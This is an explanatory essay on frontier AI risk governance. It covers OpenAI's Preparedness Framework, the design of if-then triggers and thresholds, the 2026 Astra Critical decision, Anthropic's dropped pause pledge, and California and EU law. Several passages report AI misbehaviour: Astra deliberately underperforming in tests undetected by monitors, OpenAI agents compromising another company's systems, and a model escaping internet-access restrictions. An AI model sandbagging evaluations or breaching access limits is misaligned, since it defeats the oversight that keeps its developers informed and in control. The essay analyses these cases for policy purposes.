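| Plausible | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is feasible |
| Measurable | Yes (OpenAI) | Not fully (OpenAI) | Only the software | No |
| Severe | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | Yes (OpenAI) | Only for new owners or far larger arsenals | Yes | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
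| Category | Tracked (OpenAI) | Research (OpenAI) | Research | Research |

OpenAI explains its nuclear verdict by saying that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the necessary expertise is classified. A company therefore can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. These reasons make sense for a small group trying to build its first bomb, but they have little to do with a state using automated factories to multiply its arsenal, which is the nuclear danger Forethought worries about. The useful measure of that danger is how much the factories can produce, which examining a chatbot won't reveal.

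Drone swarms raise a similar difficulty. A developer could measure how well a model coordinates drones in a simulation, but the danger also depends on how many drones a country can make. The software might also be a small specialised program rather than a frontier model. It would then fail the first test as OpenAI words it, no matter how many people the swarm could kill.

For atomically precise manufacturing, a developer could test whether a model designs molecular machines better than chemists do. But nobody has built these machines, so nobody knows which score would mean the danger is close.

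### Risks that nobody can measure yet

Requiring measurement before action delays action on risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, and those risks aren't necessarily smaller. In the table, atomically precise manufacturing falls short mainly because it doesn't exist, but by Collingridge's reasoning it would be easiest to control at this stage.

OpenAI can reply that Research Categories exist for these cases, and that a risk can move up once there is a way to test for it. This reply has some merit, because a threshold that nobody can measure would probably lead to an argument about whether a model has crossed it, and commercial pressure might settle it.

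But a Research Category is a promise to do research, with no deadline for producing a test. It also covers only the risks on the list, and the only physical technologies there are nuclear and radiological weapons. A better rule would require the company to assume that its models are above the threshold if nobody has a working test by a certain date, until it can show otherwise. The Framework already allows something similar for sandbagging. If OpenAI can't get a model to show its real ability, it can use a cautious upper estimate instead of the test score.

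The other tests also exclude some risks. The first version of the Framework covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed it from the 2025 version, saying that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unpersuasive. Harm from mass persuasion may build up slowly and have many causes, so it fits badly with a test for sudden or irreversible harm. An assessor applying the same test could miss a gradual build-up of drones by looking at each year's additions separately, since the deaths would come only later.

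### What the Framework guarantees

The Framework specifies procedures more firmly than outcomes. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number. If a model without safeguards had a 1% chance each year of causing severe harm, safeguards that cut that risk by 90% would leave a 0.1% chance, and safeguards that cut it by 99% would leave 0.01%. OpenAI could call either sufficient. This is the main complaint in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which says the 2025 version is clearly better than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

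Coggins, Saeri and colleagues went further in a 2025 paper, arguing in its title that the Framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They sorted the Framework's provisions by what each one demands, encourages or allows, and found that the chief executive could still deploy very dangerous capabilities. They are right that the chief executive makes the final decision, but a policy can influence decisions without guaranteeing them. An executive who overrules written advice leaves a record, and employees can ask for a summary of the advice and report violations.

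OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that its safeguards would still be more protective than the other developer's. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because a safeguard prevents little if the same help is available elsewhere. But if every company had this clause, the least careful company's safeguards would become the baseline for the others.

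### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described the general form of these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. His running example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The National Academies recommended the same form for biological data. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive in five years or fifty can still agree on what to do when a particular sign appears.

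A workable trigger has five parts. The table compares OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity with an invented trigger for atomically precise manufacturing.

| Part | OpenAI's cybersecurity rule | An invented rule for atomically precise manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator: what someone observes | Test scores and expert assessments | Published results on assembly by protein machinery |
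| Threshold: the result that counts | The model can attack well-defended systems without human help | Two laboratories build a stiff, non-biological component with atomic precision |
| Response: what must then happen | Halt development until suitable safeguard standards exist | Fund ten specialists and open talks on inspection |
| Responsible body: who must do it | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A named official at a science ministry |
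| Lead time: how long the response takes | Not stated | Eight years for a treaty |

The indicator has to be observable and change before the danger arrives. Waiting for a second laboratory to repeat a result guards against mistakes, but might delay the response by a year. The response should be specific enough for an outsider to see whether it has happened, and it should include conditions for ending it. Without those conditions, anyone who finds a pause inconvenient can decide that it has lasted long enough.

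A trigger also stops working if nobody is responsible for watching for it. In late July 2026, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that had assessed its most serious risks and divided the work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI still calls the Framework the basis of its approach. Dividing the work might put the assessors closer to the engineers, but it also makes it easier for each team to assume another is watching.

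The lead time determines where the threshold should be. Suppose an indicator doubles every d years, becomes dangerous at level X, and the response takes L years. The threshold should then be no higher than

$$X \times 2^{-L/d}$$

If the response takes eight years and the indicator doubles every two, people must act when the indicator reaches 1/16 of the dangerous level. If AI shortens the doubling time to one year, they must act at 1/256 of that level.

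When growth is very fast, this calculation can show that a trigger is useless. If a force of ten million drones is dangerous, the largest force doubles every six months, and a treaty takes eight years, then the threshold is about 150 drones. Many armies passed that number long ago, so a government that believed these figures should start on the treaty immediately.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

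No indicator separates danger from safety perfectly, so a threshold can miss dangerous models or flag safe ones. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. Here are invented results for three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
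| Middle | 8 | 2 | 14 | 36% |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 45 | 18% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches three more dangerous models but adds 12 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed warning does more than four times as much damage as a false alarm. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches the last two but adds another 31 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed warning does more than 15.5 times as much damage.

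The best threshold therefore depends on the cost of the response. If a missed warning costs $5 billion, the low threshold is best for a $50 million filter, the middle one for a $500 million response, and the high one for a $2 billion response. An institution can use several thresholds, with cheap measures at the lowest and expensive measures at higher ones, as OpenAI does with High and Critical.

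These sums depend on people taking the fortieth alarm as seriously as the first, but they may not, especially when four out of five alarms have been false. A low threshold is safer when the response is automatic, or when someone publishes the reasons for each false alarm so that the next test can be better.

False alarms also occur once a safeguard is running. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning to users that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers will probably complain about these interruptions, while few people notice the attacks that the safeguards prevent.

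### The Astra decision

OpenAI had its first real test of a Critical threshold in August 2026, though it involved cybersecurity rather than a physical technology. On 7 August, after several days of evaluations, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before.

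| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused internal work with it that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and limited access to its advanced cyber abilities |
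| 3 September | Released Astra |

The trigger worked in an important respect, because OpenAI accepted delay and expense before it had proof. It applied the lower standard of "cannot rule out", which catches more of the dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. OpenAI later judged that this alarm was right. Part of the expense is monitoring, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

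It is harder to say how much of the delay the trigger caused. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week training pause to that incident, so OpenAI might have paused the training even without the Framework. The threshold's clearest effects are the pause on Astra work that began by 7 August and the limits on who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

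The Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards. OpenAI paused some work on Astra but continued other work under tighter controls. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. By the company's account, it never knew that Astra was Critical while the safeguards were still inadequate, so the halt never had to take effect. That account may be accurate, but the same people decided when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were ready, and outsiders can't check whether they delayed one decision until they had made the other.

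The warning was also short, with about six months between the first High model and the finding that Astra might be Critical. A company can strengthen its security in that time, but a legislature would struggle to write and pass a law. If AI capabilities in biology advanced at a similar pace, a government that waited for a High rating before ordering protective equipment might not receive it before a Critical model arrived.

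Future indicators may also be less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers set up conditions that pushed Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had seen this mainly in such tests and found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, a threshold gives no protection if a model can deliberately stay below it. Astra also scored 100% on one public cyber test, which doesn't show how far its ability exceeds the top of the scale. OpenAI feared that the model had seen the material before, so it built a newer test.

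OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. As in July, it was responding to an incident rather than a test score. A good set of triggers should therefore include accidents and near misses, which can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

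No one can halt work on a physical technology the way OpenAI could with Astra. OpenAI owned the model, could suspend work on it within a day and could choose its customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. Laboratories in several countries have the skills that making mirror bacteria would require, and they answer to different governments. The Astra decision is good evidence that one organisation will follow a rule about its own product, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that rival states would obey a trigger that made them give up an advantage.

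### Has OpenAI rewritten its rules?

In the 2025 Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra received its Critical rating two weeks later, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's news page *Safety* lists several other safety documents from October and early November, including a revised specification of how its models should behave.

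OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

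A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the next step is safe enough. Under a trigger, by contrast, development continues until someone finds a warning sign. Safety cases would suit dangers that are hard to measure, because ignorance would count against going ahead. They would also stop far more harmless work, so they make most sense for a few very large projects.

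### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

If a rival is three months behind, a company that stops alone can delay a dangerous ability by at most three months, and the most careful developer loses its lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says in an essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

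But three months can be enough to finish a safeguard, and outsiders can't easily enforce a promise that depends on a company's lead, because they don't know how far ahead the company is or how far ahead it thinks it needs to be. A company is also least likely to meet the condition when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic later slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that, according to Amodei, the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore slow down without a binding rule, though it can also find a way round a rule it has.

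*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The newsletter still accepts that something was delayed, because the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Penalties for lying can make a private decision more credible even when no law requires the decision.

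### What the law requires

One of the two sets of legal duties that matter most for these frameworks comes from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of victims, but the law covers only certain routes to harm, such as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

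A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets it change the framework, even to weaken its commitments, if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A million dollars is also very little compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Companies may worry more about publicity and lawsuits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The Code covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In Europe, OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation even though it removed persuasion from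 its own Framework.

OpenAI (2026) addresses both sets of duties in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. That document says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If so, OpenAI could perhaps fail to follow one of those practices without breaking the law.

Neither law names a level of ability at which development must stop. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposal still lacks most of the five parts of a trigger, including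 the indicator, the thresholds and the body that would enforce them. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. A fixed wait is easier to check than a capability threshold, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models.

Rules that bind all the main developers would remove much of the reason for OpenAI's exception for rivals and Anthropic's condition about its lead. But both laws place their duties on companies that develop AI models, so a drone manufacturer or a laboratory building molecular machines has no duty under them to assess what its own work might make possible. The new American policy on life-sciences research covers mirror organisms, but it is mainly a condition of federal funding. Governments could start by adding a similar condition to grants for molecular engineering, requiring a laboratory that builds the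 first stiff component with protein machinery to tell a named official. This would cost almost nothing, but the official would need to have a plan ready before a report arrived.
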